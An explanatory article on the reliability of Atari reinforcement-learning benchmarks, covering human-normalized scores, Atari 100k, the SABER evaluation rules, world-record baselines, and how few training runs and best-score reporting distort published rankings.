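# How reliable are Atari sample-efficiency results and human-normalized scores?

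## How Atari games are used to measure learning from little data

Since the early 2010s, AI researchers have used games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, as a standard test of learning programs. A program practises a game for a fixed amount of time, improves by trial and error, and ends with a score. Researchers then express that score as a fraction of a human player's score, average it over many games, and rank programs by the result. When the practice time is short, the ranking is used to measure sample efficiency, which means how well a program performs after a given amount of game experience, or how little experience it needs to reach a given score. Claims that machines are getting faster at learning from little data rest partly on these rankings, and two papers, from 2019 and 2021, questioned whether the scores are reliable enough to support them.

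The programs learn by reinforcement learning. The learning program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward, without being shown the right moves. In an Atari game, the observation is the picture on the screen, the action is a joystick movement, and the reward is usually the change in the game's score.

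*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software used in this work. The software wraps an emulator of the old Atari console. It sends one of 18 joystick actions to the game, returns the screen, and tracks the score and whether the game has ended. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test general competence, so they looked for tasks that were varied, interesting to people, and built by someone other than the researchers whose methods were being tested. Atari games met all of these conditions, and the emulator can run them at up to 100 times normal speed.

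### Frames, steps and hours

At normal speed, the emulator produces 60 frames, or still pictures, per second. Usually the agent chooses an action, and the emulator repeats it for four frames before the agent chooses again. Each choice is a step, so a step normally lasts four frames, or a fifteenth of a second.

The older and larger Atari benchmark gives an agent 200 million frames in each game. Atari 100k, which goes back to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. Each step covers four frames, so the older budget is 500 times larger, although comparing the two figures directly would suggest a factor of 2,000.

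| | Atari 100k | 200-million-frame benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per game | 100,000 | 50 million |
| Frames per game | 400,000 | 200 million |
| Play at 60 frames a second | about 1.9 hours | about 926 hours |
| Number of games | 26 | often 57 |

So the large benchmark amounts to more than 38 days of play without a break, and the small one to an evening. (Kaiser and colleagues actually used 102,400 steps, or 114 minutes.)

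Kaiser and colleagues kept only games in which either their own agent, SimPLe, or an established algorithm called Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 steps, so the 26 games are not a random sample of Atari. They do not include Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard exploration game. An average over the 26 therefore covers only games in which some learning in two hours was already known to be possible.

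Researchers can compare agents' sample efficiency in two ways. One is to fix a score and count the steps each agent needs to reach it. Kaiser and colleagues mostly did this, taking SimPLe's score after 100,000 steps and counting how many steps Rainbow and another algorithm, PPO, needed to match it. In the game Freeway, Rainbow needed more than ten times as many. The other way is to fix the number of steps and compare scores, which is how papers now normally use Atari 100k. This is more convenient because nobody has to keep running a slow learner until it catches up, which it may never do. The reasoning is that if two agents have had the same amount of experience, the one that plays better has learned more from each step.

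This holds only at the chosen budget. SimPLe was well ahead of PPO at 100,000 steps but only level with it at 500,000. The budget also counts only steps played in the real game. SimPLe builds a model of each game and trains inside it, and the 15.2 million steps it took there don't count. A sample-efficient agent can therefore need a great deal of computation to train. The comparison is also unfair if the rival was tuned for a different budget. Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for one million steps. After other researchers retuned it for scarce data, SimPLe did better in half of the 26 games and worse in the other half.

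### The human-normalized score

Raw scores from different games do not mix. A good score is about 15 in Pong and several thousand in Asterix, so a plain average would mostly reflect the games that hand out points by the thousand. Bellemare and colleagues proposed rescaling each game between two reference scores. The version that became standard uses random play as the lower reference and a human player as the upper one:

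human-normalized score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play comes out as 0 and the reference human as 1, or 100%.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists reference scores of 1.5 for random play and 30.5 for the human. An agent that scores 16 is halfway between the two, so its normalized score is (16 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5) = 14.5 / 29 = 0.5. The scale has no upper limit. Double DQN, an agent from the mid-2010s, scored 418.5, for a normalized score of 14.4, or 1,440%. Other tables list 1.7 for random play instead of 1.5, which barely changes these results.

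The human scores now used to normalize Atari results have been the standard for about eleven years. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still uses 30.5 as the human score for Breakout. Like Toromanoff and colleagues, it credits the human scores to the 2015 paper on DQN, the DeepMind agent that made Atari a popular benchmark. This conventional attribution may not be quite right, because *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) lists the same scores but takes them from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015), the DeepMind paper that tested agents on 57 games. A second set was also in circulation at the time. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) gives the human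 9.3 points in Pong, compared with 14.6 in the current set. An agent scoring 9.3 would have a human-normalized score of 100% under the 9.3 baseline and 85% under the current one.

Bellemare and colleagues had doubts about human reference scores from the start. They pointed out that people often play without trying to maximize the score and bring prior knowledge that an agent lacks.

### From one game played to one number published

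A headline figure such as "median human-normalized score 0.4" is the product of several rounds of averaging.

The smallest unit is the test episode, one play of the game from reset to game over. Luck affects any single episode, so researchers average the trained agent's scores over many. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) averaged 100 episodes played after training had finished. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) averaged 200, but used whichever saved copy of the agent had scored highest during training. In both cases, the average is the score for one training run, in which an agent is trained completely from scratch on one game.

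Running the same algorithm twice on the same game usually produces different scores. The neural network starts from different random values, and the agent happens to try different actions early on, so it sees and learns from different parts of the game. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic can also introduce small differences. Researchers therefore average several runs to get one score per game. On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that most papers used three or five runs, and a few used ten or twenty.

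Studies use so few runs because training takes a lot of GPU time. Agarwal and Castro (2021) report in *RLiable* that five runs on each of 50 games at 200 million frames take more than 1,000 days of GPU time. Atari 100k takes much less, but some agents still train slowly on it. On a single GPU, Lu and colleagues needed about four hours per game to train the agent DreamerV3 and 145 to 150 hours per game to train another recent agent, DIAMOND. At that rate, a single run of DIAMOND on each of the 26 games would occupy the GPU for more than five months.

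It is easy to confuse the spread across test episodes with the spread across training runs. Many papers print a score with a "±" after it, and the meaning depends entirely on what varied. If one trained agent played 20 episodes, the "±" describes how steadily that particular agent plays. It contains no information about what a second training run would have produced. Suppose that runs differ from one another with standard deviation σ_run, and that episodes of one trained agent differ with standard deviation σ_episode. The average over N runs with K episodes each then has variance

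σ_run² / N + σ_episode² / (N × K)

Running more test episodes shrinks only the second term. With a single run, the first term keeps its full size however many episodes the agent plays, and it cannot be estimated, because measuring variation between runs requires at least two.

Lu and colleagues trained each agent once per game and reported the spread over 20 test episodes, which they label as such. Their copy of an agent called TWISTER scored 0 in all 20 episodes of Freeway, so the table reads 0.0 ± 0.0. TWISTER's published score in Freeway is 32. Freeway gives no points until the player has crossed a busy road, so an agent that never stumbles on a complete crossing has nothing to learn from. The two scores may come from different test procedures as well as different runs, and the table doesn't show which explains the gap. Reading "± 0.0" as the algorithm's margin of error would still be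 a serious mistake, because it covers only one trained agent. Kaiser and colleagues saw something similar with SimPLe, where the best of five runs was often much better than the average.

The last round of averaging goes across games. Write x(m, n) for the normalized score of run n on game m. The average over the N runs on a game is

x̄(m) = [x(m, 1) + x(m, 2) + … + x(m, N)] / N

and the headline number is either the mean or the median of these per-game averages, over the 26 games of Atari 100k or the 57 or so of the larger benchmark. The median is the score of the game in the middle once all the games are in order; with 26 games it is halfway between the 13th and the 14th.

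Mean and median scores can differ widely for the same agent. Lu and colleagues list raw scores for their single run of DreamerV3 on each of the 26 games. The normalized scores have a mean of 0.81 and a median of 0.38. The agent beat the reference human in only four games, even though its mean is close to human level. Two of those games, Boxing (6.9) and Krull (4.2), account for more than half of the total, and the mean of the other 24 is 0.42. The Boxing score is so high because the agent scored 82.7 points in a game where the reference human scored only 12 more than random play, which makes the denominator very small. In Private Eye, where the human reached 69,571, the agent's 100 points normalize to 0.001.

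In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues found that one of their methods looked far superior on the mean purely because of its result in Zaxxon. The median became the usual headline figure on Atari 100k because it resists such outliers, but it does this by ignoring much of the information in the scores. In the DreamerV3 example, the median depends on the scores in Battle Zone and Gopher, and doubling the agent's score in Krull or Kangaroo would not change it.

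### The two critiques

Toromanoff and colleagues question the human score in the denominator of human-normalized scores, which they consider too low to justify claims of superhuman play. They also question the evaluation protocol, the rules for how an agent is trained, tested and scored. Papers differ on how long an episode may last, how much randomness the emulator adds, and which episodes count towards the result. Raw scores obtained under different rules are not comparable, and normalizing them does not fix this.

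Agarwal and colleagues, including Marc Bellemare, who had led the work on the Arcade Learning Environment, keep the usual human reference scores but question how papers then average the results. Their main objection is to reporting a mean or median from a handful of runs without stating its uncertainty. They also object when papers change which score counts as the result of a run and then compare the outcome with older work. They recommend replacing medians reported alone with confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all run scores.

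## The human baseline and the rules of play

Human-normalized scores use a professional games tester as the human baseline. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) quotes the test conditions from the 2015 DQN paper. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the average became the reference score. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at the normal 60 frames per second, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. This description covers 49 games, and the conditions for the others are less clear. The table now in use may come from a later DeepMind paper, so the 2015 conditions may not apply to every score in it.

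The human tester had two hours of practice, almost exactly the budget of Atari 100k. That makes the tester a reasonable comparison for how well a player does after two hours, except that an adult already knows about balls, ladders and enemies. But two hours is very little practice if the score is supposed to represent what people can do. On the 200-million-frame benchmark, the agent has played for more than 38 days, so calling it "superhuman" because it beats someone with two hours of practice is much harder to defend. Toromanoff and colleagues object to this use of the human score.

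The human scores come from games capped at five minutes. Later papers, including the Rainbow paper, kept those scores but let agents play for up to 30 minutes. In a game where a competent player never dies, an agent exactly as good as the human tester could score about six times as many points.

### World records as the reference

In July 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues searched Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video-game records, and found world records for 58 of the 61 games they were studying. On the usual human-normalized scale, these records have a median score of about 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, then the leading general agent, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

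The gap differs enormously between games. The last column below applies the usual formula to the raw scores in their table.

| Game | Random play | Reference human | World record | Record on the usual scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | about 4,580,000% |
| Atlantis | 22,188 | 29,028 | 10,604,840 | about 155,000% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 243 | 6,952 | 290,090 | about 4,300% |
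| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | about 3,000% |
| Pong | −20.3 | 14.6 | 21 | about 118% |

In Video Pinball, the tester beat random play by only about 1,950 points, so the denominator is tiny and the record is about 4.6 million percent. This one game accounts for about 85% of the 99,300% mean, which covers the 54 games that have both a human score and a record. Without it, the mean would be about 14,700%. The median, which lies between the values for Kung Fu Master and Ms. Pac-Man, is much less sensitive to such outliers. It supports the main point that the tester was far below the limit of human play in most games. In Pong, Skiing, Freeway and Private Eye, however, the record is less than 150% on the tester's scale.

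Toromanoff and colleagues therefore propose a record-normalized score, which puts the world record in place of the tester's score:

record-normalized score = (agent score − random score) / (record score − random score)

The paper's own agent, Rainbow-IQN, averaged about 175 points in Breakout. That score is (175 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5), or about 600%, on the usual scale and (175 − 1.5) / (864 − 1.5), or about 20%, on the record scale.

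The records also have weaknesses as a reference. A record is the best game anyone has submitted, while an agent's score is an average over many episodes, so even an agent that plays as well as the record holder would usually score below 100%. Toromanoff and colleagues also had to extrapolate a few records, such as the one for Enduro, because the site lists something other than the game's score. Seven other records are 999,999 or 1,000,000, probably because the score counter goes no higher.

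Still, the record scale reveals poor play that the usual scale hides. After 200 million frames, both Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN were below 10% of the record in most games, and Toromanoff and colleagues could often see why. In River Raid, the player flies a jet that needs fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it lets the player fly for longer. The agents shot the fuel and soon died. In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes. The training method caps every reward at 1, so the single large reward for a perfect game counted no more than the reward for one pin, and the agent earned more capped reward by knocking the pins down one at a time.

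### The SABER rules

The second half of the critique concerns the evaluation protocol. Toromanoff and colleagues propose SABER, a standardized Atari benchmark for general reinforcement learning, which applies the same rules in training and testing. Several of the rules come from Machado and colleagues' 2018 paper *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*.

SABER uses sticky actions, so the emulator repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. Without this randomness the emulator is deterministic, and the same joystick moves always lead to the same result. An agent can then memorize a good sequence of moves and replay it without reacting to the screen. Machado and colleagues found that sticky actions greatly reduced the performance of an algorithm that exploited determinism, but did not reduce DQN's.

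Another SABER rule withholds the signal that a life has been lost. Most of the games give the player several lives. DQN and Rainbow were trained on episodes that ended at the first lost life, which teaches an agent directly that dying is bad, and were then tested on whole games. Under SABER, an episode ends only when the game is over, so the agent has to learn that dying is bad from the points it misses afterwards.

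The agent must also choose from all 18 joystick actions. In many earlier papers, it could choose only from the actions that do something in the game being played, which gave it some knowledge of that game. The shorter lists also differ between versions of the Atari software, and one such difference made published Breakout results hard to reproduce.

The largest change is that SABER removes the time limit on an episode. Machado and colleagues stopped play after five minutes, and most later work stopped it after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Several strong agents had almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they had all played until time ran out, and the small differences between them came from luck rather than better learning. Errors are also harder to spot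 when papers don't state the limit. Toromanoff and colleagues say the highest published Atlantis score, 2,311,815 for PPO, is almost certainly wrong because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

Without the limit, some episodes never end. A bug in the emulator regularly froze Battle Zone, where more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a point nor finished the game. SABER ends an episode after five minutes without reward, or after 100 hours regardless. The five-minute rule also ends episodes in which an agent has learned to do nothing, for instance by never serving in Tennis.

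Another bug can make raw scores misleading. When the score in Asterix reaches one million, the emulator gives a reward of minus one million and the total restarts from zero. An agent that plays almost perfectly can pass through zero many times and finish with an essentially random score, so a weaker agent may have the higher published score. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same bug in Video Pinball and Defender, and recommend ignoring these huge negative rewards.

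### How much the rules change the result

Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, no life signal and all 18 actions. They kept the 30-minute limit for this test so they could compare the result with Rainbow's published scores. The median record-normalized score fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, and the mean from 24.10% to 17.09%. The median drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the median gap between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules, about 1.8 points, which reflects all of Rainbow's algorithmic improvements over DQN combined.

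The three rules may not account for the whole drop. The published scores came from different code and from the best saved copy of each agent, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged 100 consecutive training episodes. Their figures also come from a single training run per game. But anyone who copies a rival's scores from an older paper faces the same problem, and the comparison gives a fair idea of how far off a copied score can be.

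They then varied the time limit alone:

| Limit per episode | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| None (SABER) | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN is Rainbow with a different method for predicting the range of future rewards, and Toromanoff and colleagues present it as the new state of the art. It scores higher than Rainbow at every time limit. But Rainbow with a 30-minute limit has the same median score as Rainbow-IQN with a five-minute limit, so comparing the two under those limits would show no improvement in the median.

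The evidence for the improvement is weak. One run on one game took almost a week on a GPU, so Toromanoff and colleagues trained each agent only once per game across the full benchmark. They did five runs on 14 games, and the median over those games had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points between runs. If the median over all 58 games varies by a similar amount, the difference between two single-run medians has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28 points, which is almost as large as the 0.30-point gap they report. The median over 58 games may well vary less, but one run isn't enough to tell. The 14 games are also not a neutral sample, because Toromanoff and colleagues favoured games where the two agents' first runs had differed most.

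One of the differences is consistent across runs. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN learned to keep playing indefinitely in all five runs, while Rainbow never did. The protocol counts endless play as 200% of the record when computing the mean, so Asteroids accounts for more than half of the 6.35-point gap between the two means.

### How long a game should last

Agarwal and colleagues object to the record baseline because people played for hours to set these records, while researchers usually stop agents after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues agree about the hours, but cite them as a reason to abolish the 30-minute limit. The comparison is therefore consistent under the full SABER rules. Dividing a 30-minute score by a record that took hours is inconsistent, and the 4.20% and 2.61% above were calculated this way. Those two figures are comparable with each other, but both understate how well Rainbow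 plays relative to a record holder with the same amount of time.

Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, adopts the records but restores the 30-minute limit. Fan argues that a limit rewards agents for scoring quickly, and that without one an agent in Kangaroo may circle forever. The Kangaroo objection is a good one, since Toromanoff and colleagues themselves saw agents settle into loops that repeatedly earned small rewards, and ending a game after five minutes without reward does not stop such a loop. But combining a 30-minute limit with all-time records brings back the mismatch that Agarwal and colleagues criticized. It would be cleaner to collect human scores under the same limit as the agents.

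*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 20 Atari games. Each run lasts exactly 30 seconds of game time, compared with up to 100 hours in SABER, and the game restarts at once if the player loses early. Fu and colleagues first let the models play until game over, but found that scores varied too much from run to run, because a model that happened to survive also had more time to score. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played Demon Attack, the standard deviation fell from 36.3 (mean 70.0) to 13.7 (mean 41.0) after the switch to 30-second runs. In Phoenix it fell less, from 106.6 to 86.6.

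Their second reason was that a sentence in the prompt about staying alive could change the score. The evidence for this is weaker. The sentence raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average in Phoenix from 177.9 to 195.4, a small change compared with the spread between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced fewer survival-focused explanations when the sentence was included.

A 30-second window is too short to test whether a player copes with the later stages of a game. Fu and colleagues also turn off sticky actions to remove randomness, whereas SABER requires them. This makes sense for testing whether models can follow moving objects, but it also means that AtariBench and SABER scores for the same game are barely comparable.

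### Which human?

In 2020, DeepMind announced Agent57, which beat the reference human in all 57 games of the standard benchmark. GamesBeat quotes its developers as claiming "above-human performance on all tasks in the Atari57 benchmark". Whether that is true depends on which human Agent57 is compared with, and at least one forecast depended on that choice.

In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games" without game-specific knowledge. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026, though only about 20 people answered each version of the question. Grace, writing for AI Impacts, judged that Agent57 had probably reached this milestone, well ahead of the median forecast. This judgement seems right, because the question specified professional testers and the baseline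 for most of the games was a professional tester's score. Grace doubted that the testers were top players, having easily found higher scores online. Agent57 would not have met the standard if the question had asked about champions, since more than a year later Fan counted at least 35 human records that the leading algorithms had not broken.

Fan also wants learning speed to count as part of superhuman play. Agent57 trained on about 100 billion frames per game, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of continuous play, longer than the Atari 2600 had existed. That training is also about 230,000 times as long as the tester's two hours of practice. On this view, Agent57 plays better than the tester but learns far more slowly, which readers can't see from a normalized score reported without the amount of training. Fan's proposed measure, which divides the score by the number of training frames, is less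 convincing. Learning usually slows over time, so stopping training early can raise an agent's ratio. Fan also co-developed GDI, the method that ranks first in several of the review's rankings.

Ordinary players are at the other end of the scale. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, recruited people online to play 15 Atari games in a web browser, and kept the results of 128 of them. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played it for another 15, with a bonus of up to £3 for good scores. On average, they did worse than the old baseline in all 15 games, and slightly worse than random play in Boxing. Normalizing their scores in the usual way gives a median of about 14%, after correcting two baseline entries that seem to have been shifted by a row.

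So the tester, whom Toromanoff and colleagues call a beginner and Blüml and colleagues call an expert, was far better than casual players and far worse than record holders. When Lu and colleagues trained DreamerV3 once on each Atari 100k game, the median human-normalized score was 38%, which looks poor compared with the tester but fairly good compared with the online players. This comparison is rough because the two sets of games differ and the online players had practised for minutes rather than hours.

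A study by Blüml and colleagues further complicates the idea of a human level. They altered the games, mostly to make them easier, and tested both people and already trained agents on the altered versions without further practice. People improved in 13 of the 15 games, while most agents got much worse. In Freeway, an agent called C51 scored 32, above the human tester's 29.6. When they stopped all the cars, so that the player only had to walk across an empty road, C51 scored 0, while the human average rose from about 18 to 36. IMPALA, one of the six agents with published scores for this test, coped as well as the people did.

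## What 100 training runs per game showed about published rankings

Even if two agents play under identical rules, one may score higher by luck, especially with only three or five training runs per game. To test how far such small experiments can be trusted, Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games, then worked out what smaller studies of the same algorithms would have reported.

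All five algorithms build on Rainbow. DER (data-efficient Rainbow) is Rainbow with its settings retuned for scarce data. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency in deep reinforcement learning for Atari* (2020) studies OTR (over-trained Rainbow), which trains more heavily on the same amount of play. DrQ randomly shifts the screen images during training so the network doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. CURL crops each image in two random ways and trains the network to match the two crops. SPR (self-predictive representations) trains the network to predict its own internal description of the game up to five steps ahead.

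Agarwal and colleagues ran DrQ in two versions, which brought the total to six configurations. With 100 runs on each of 26 games, that made 15,600 runs. They added another 100 runs per game for DER to estimate its true score more accurately, for a total of 18,200. Each run took three to five hours, so the study used between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

The researchers used the 100 runs to simulate smaller studies without more training. To simulate a five-run study, they drew five runs at random from the 100, allowing repeats, and computed the median human-normalized score. They did this 100,000 times. The spread of the resulting medians shows how much a five-run result depends on luck. Their average is the expected median for a five-run study of the algorithm.

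### Published medians and expected medians

Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020) introduced SPR in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* and listed the published medians of all five algorithms side by side. The last column below gives the expected medians for studies of three to 100 runs, read roughly from graphs by Agarwal and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Runs per game in the published result | Published median | Expected median |
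|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 10 | 0.415 | 0.345–0.39 |
| DrQ | 5 | 0.268 | 0.27–0.30 (standard settings) |
| OTR | 5 | 0.204 | 0.115–0.13 |
| CURL | 20 | 0.175 | 0.095–0.11 |
| DER | 5 | 0.161 | 0.18–0.195 |

SPR and DrQ keep the top two places, but DER moves from last to third, ahead of OTR and CURL. OTR's published median is more than 50% higher than its expected median.

The DrQ row in the table shows a second version of DrQ, which uses the standard settings for random actions in training and testing. Its agent takes a random action 0.1% of the time during testing, while the agent in the original DrQ code does so 5% of the time, which is unusually often. Agarwal and Castro list DrQ among the algorithms whose published medians were too high.

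Schwarzer and colleagues reported that SPR improved on DrQ by 55%, a gap of about 0.15. In the 100-run study, SPR still looked better than DrQ with standard settings, but the gap was about 0.08, roughly half as large. Max Schwarzer, one of SPR's developers, worked on both papers.

Individual games show why small studies vary so much. DER's scores in Hero fall into separate clusters, and a few of its runs in Bank Heist score far higher than the rest. An average of five runs depends heavily on how many of the rare good ones it happens to include. *NASDAQ* (2026) still uses five runs per game, but reports a 95% interval beside each average. Its five runs of SPR in Bank Heist average 180 points, with an interval from 34 to 432.

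Fixing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, does not make scores reproducible. Agarwal and colleagues ran two sets of 100 DER runs with the same seeds and found little correlation between the scores of runs that shared a seed, because the GPU arithmetic still varies. A researcher who reruns someone else's five seeds may therefore get five quite different results.

### How many runs a median needs

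Agarwal and colleagues estimate that Atari 100k medians need closer to 50–100 runs, which few research groups can afford. Experimenters often assume that 20 or 30 are enough.

They also tested how large an improvement can be detected by comparing medians. They compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage, using separate sets of runs for the two. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. When they left the scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by as much as 20%, so even 100 runs look barely sufficient for detecting a 10% improvement.

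With five runs, the 95% interval for SPR's gain over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18. Because the interval contains zero, five runs could not rule out that SPR was no better than DrQ, or even slightly worse. But this is not evidence that the two are equal, since the interval also contains the gain of 0.08 found with 100 runs, and gains twice that size. The same problem is clearer in the comparison of SPR with DER, where 5 to 15 runs were not enough to establish a gain but larger numbers of runs were.

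Scores on individual games can also provide evidence when the median is inconclusive. Schwarzer and colleagues reported that SPR beat DrQ in 23 of the 26 games. If each game were a fair coin toss, a result that lopsided would almost never happen. DrQ's random actions during testing may explain some of SPR's wins, but the 23 wins are still much stronger evidence than the difference between two medians from a few runs.

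### Why the median itself is biased

When each game has only a few runs, the median score across games can be wrong on average as well as noisy. Suppose a benchmark has three games. The agent always scores 0 in game A and 1 in game B. In game C it scores 0 in 80% of runs and 3 in the other 20%, so its true average there is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The true median across the three games is therefore 0.6.

Now suppose researchers train the agent once per game. Four times out of five, the agent scores 0 on game C, and the median of 0, 0 and 1 is 0. One time out of five, it scores 3, and the median of 0, 1 and 3 is 1. The expected median is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, a third of the true value. Averaging the medians from a thousand such studies would still give about 0.2.

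This happens because the median doesn't reflect how good the rare success was. Game B becomes the middle game whether game C scores 1 or 3, so both scores give the same median. Averaging several runs within each game before taking the median reduces the problem. With five runs per game, the expected median in this example rises to about 0.51.

The bias can also go the other way. If game C gave 1 in 80% of runs and −2 in the rest, its true average and the true median would both be 0.4, but the expected median from single runs would be 0.8. The bias doesn't cancel when researchers compare two algorithms, since it may push one score up and the other down.

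SPR's expected median score is about 0.03 higher with 100 runs than with five, which is about 36% of its 0.08 advantage over DrQ with standard settings. Five-run studies of SPR would therefore understate its score on average, but any single study can still land well above that average. The published ten-run figure of 0.415, for example, was too high.

In the SPR paper, Schwarzer and colleagues had already called the median unreliable. They used ten runs, twice as many as most earlier work, and added scores normalized against DQN instead of a human.

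### Reporting the best result

CURL's published median is far above the expected value, even though it comes from 20 runs per game, more than any other in the table. Much of the gap comes from how the CURL researchers scored their agents. They evaluated each agent ten times during training and reported the highest score, while the usual practice was to report the score at the end.

Taking the highest of several evaluation scores tends to overstate an agent's performance because it favors lucky evaluations. If ten evaluations had the same true average and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the truth. This figure doesn't apply directly to CURL, because evaluations of one agent during training are not independent and the early ones are usually worse. The maximum is still biased upward, though, and more runs do not remove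 the bias, because every run contributes its own inflated maximum.

*CURL* (2020) reports a median score of 17.5% for CURL and 16.1% for DER, with CURL ahead in 19 of the 26 games. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's scoring rule to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published results. DER was also clearly better when they compared the two at the end of training. The reported improvement over DER therefore came from scoring the two algorithms differently.

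Agarwal and colleagues used their own version of DER and had it look ahead 10 steps of reward when learning, instead of 20. DrQ and SPR also use 10. Some of DER's advantage over CURL may come from that change, so the comparison doesn't prove that CURL's training method made DER worse.

SUNRISE trains five agents together on top of DER and favors actions whose estimated values vary more across the agents. *SUNRISE* (2020) reports averages of three runs per game that are higher than the baseline's in 23 of the 26 games. Agarwal and colleagues found that these averages also involved a maximum, because they came from the best of eight settings, chosen separately for each game.

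They then gave DER the same advantage by treating runs of a single DER configuration as if they came from eight different settings and keeping the best three-run average for each game. This alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's reported improvement. SUNRISE may still be better than DER, but the published scores do not show by how much.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that "train N agents and keep the best" is a different algorithm and needs several independent runs of its own, so choosing the best result isn't justified just because someone who wants a good game-playing program could do the same. This method would also use more than the 100,000 steps, or two hours of play, that Atari 100k allows per game. Eight settings with three runs each take 24 × 100,000 = 2.4 million steps per game.

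Researchers sometimes selected scores in the same way to favour a rival method. Earlier papers disagreed about SimPLe's scores, and the CURL paper used the highest published one for each game. This was meant to be fair, but no single experiment produced the resulting median of 14.4%. The OTR paper reports a median of 10.2% for SimPLe.

### The larger benchmark

Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed scores from the 200-million-frame benchmark, using 55 games with sticky actions. Most of the algorithms had five runs per game, but the available scores for two DeepMind agents came from fewer, with two runs for Muesli and one for MuZero.

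C51, which predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of only their average, had a reputation as a large improvement over DQN. But DQN's intervals overlapped substantially with C51's when DQN used Adam, a newer method of adjusting the network's weights. Much of C51's apparent advantage over the original DQN could therefore have come from an ordinary change in how the network was trained. M-IQN's developers had claimed a higher median than Rainbow's, but those intervals also overlapped heavily, and M-IQN had only three runs per game.

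Two algorithms can have overlapping intervals even when the data clearly favour one of them, so the proper check is an interval for the difference, as in the SPR and DrQ comparison. The reanalysis shows that the published medians were not enough to establish that C51 improves on DQN with Adam or that M-IQN improves on Rainbow, but it doesn't rule out either improvement.

The ranking also depended on the summary statistic. Some algorithms changed rank when Agarwal and colleagues replaced the median with the interquartile mean, their preferred average.

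### The same algorithm in different code

Training more runs reduces random error but doesn't remove differences caused by the code. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five widely used implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, using the same settings for all five and training each one five times per game.

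Three versions, from the software libraries Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL, beat the human reference score in half of their runs. The other two, from RLlib and Tianshou, did so in less than 15%. Hundal and colleagues had started from the libraries' example code, as an ordinary user would. Tianshou's developers later traced their version's poor results to a misleading code example.

The three better versions looked equally good when compared across all the games, but they differed significantly in nine individual games. In Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2.09 million points, compared with 881,000 for Stable Baselines3 and 946,000 for CleanRL, because Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped each episode after 108,000 frames (30 minutes), while Baselines let it run longer. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same limit, its Atlantis average fell to 848,000, and the significant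 differences disappeared in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis.

Six games still showed differences. In Chopper Command, Baselines scored 914 even with the corrected limit, while the other two scored more than 5,500. Developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later found two further inconsistencies in the code that might explain the remaining gaps.

Some of the nine differences could be due to chance, because 56 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three significant results even if the versions were identical. Only four of the nine, in Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull, pass a strict correction for the number of tests. The differences in Atlantis and Chopper Command are too large to dismiss as luck. Using 100 runs instead of five would make each version's average more precise, but the averages in those two games would still differ.

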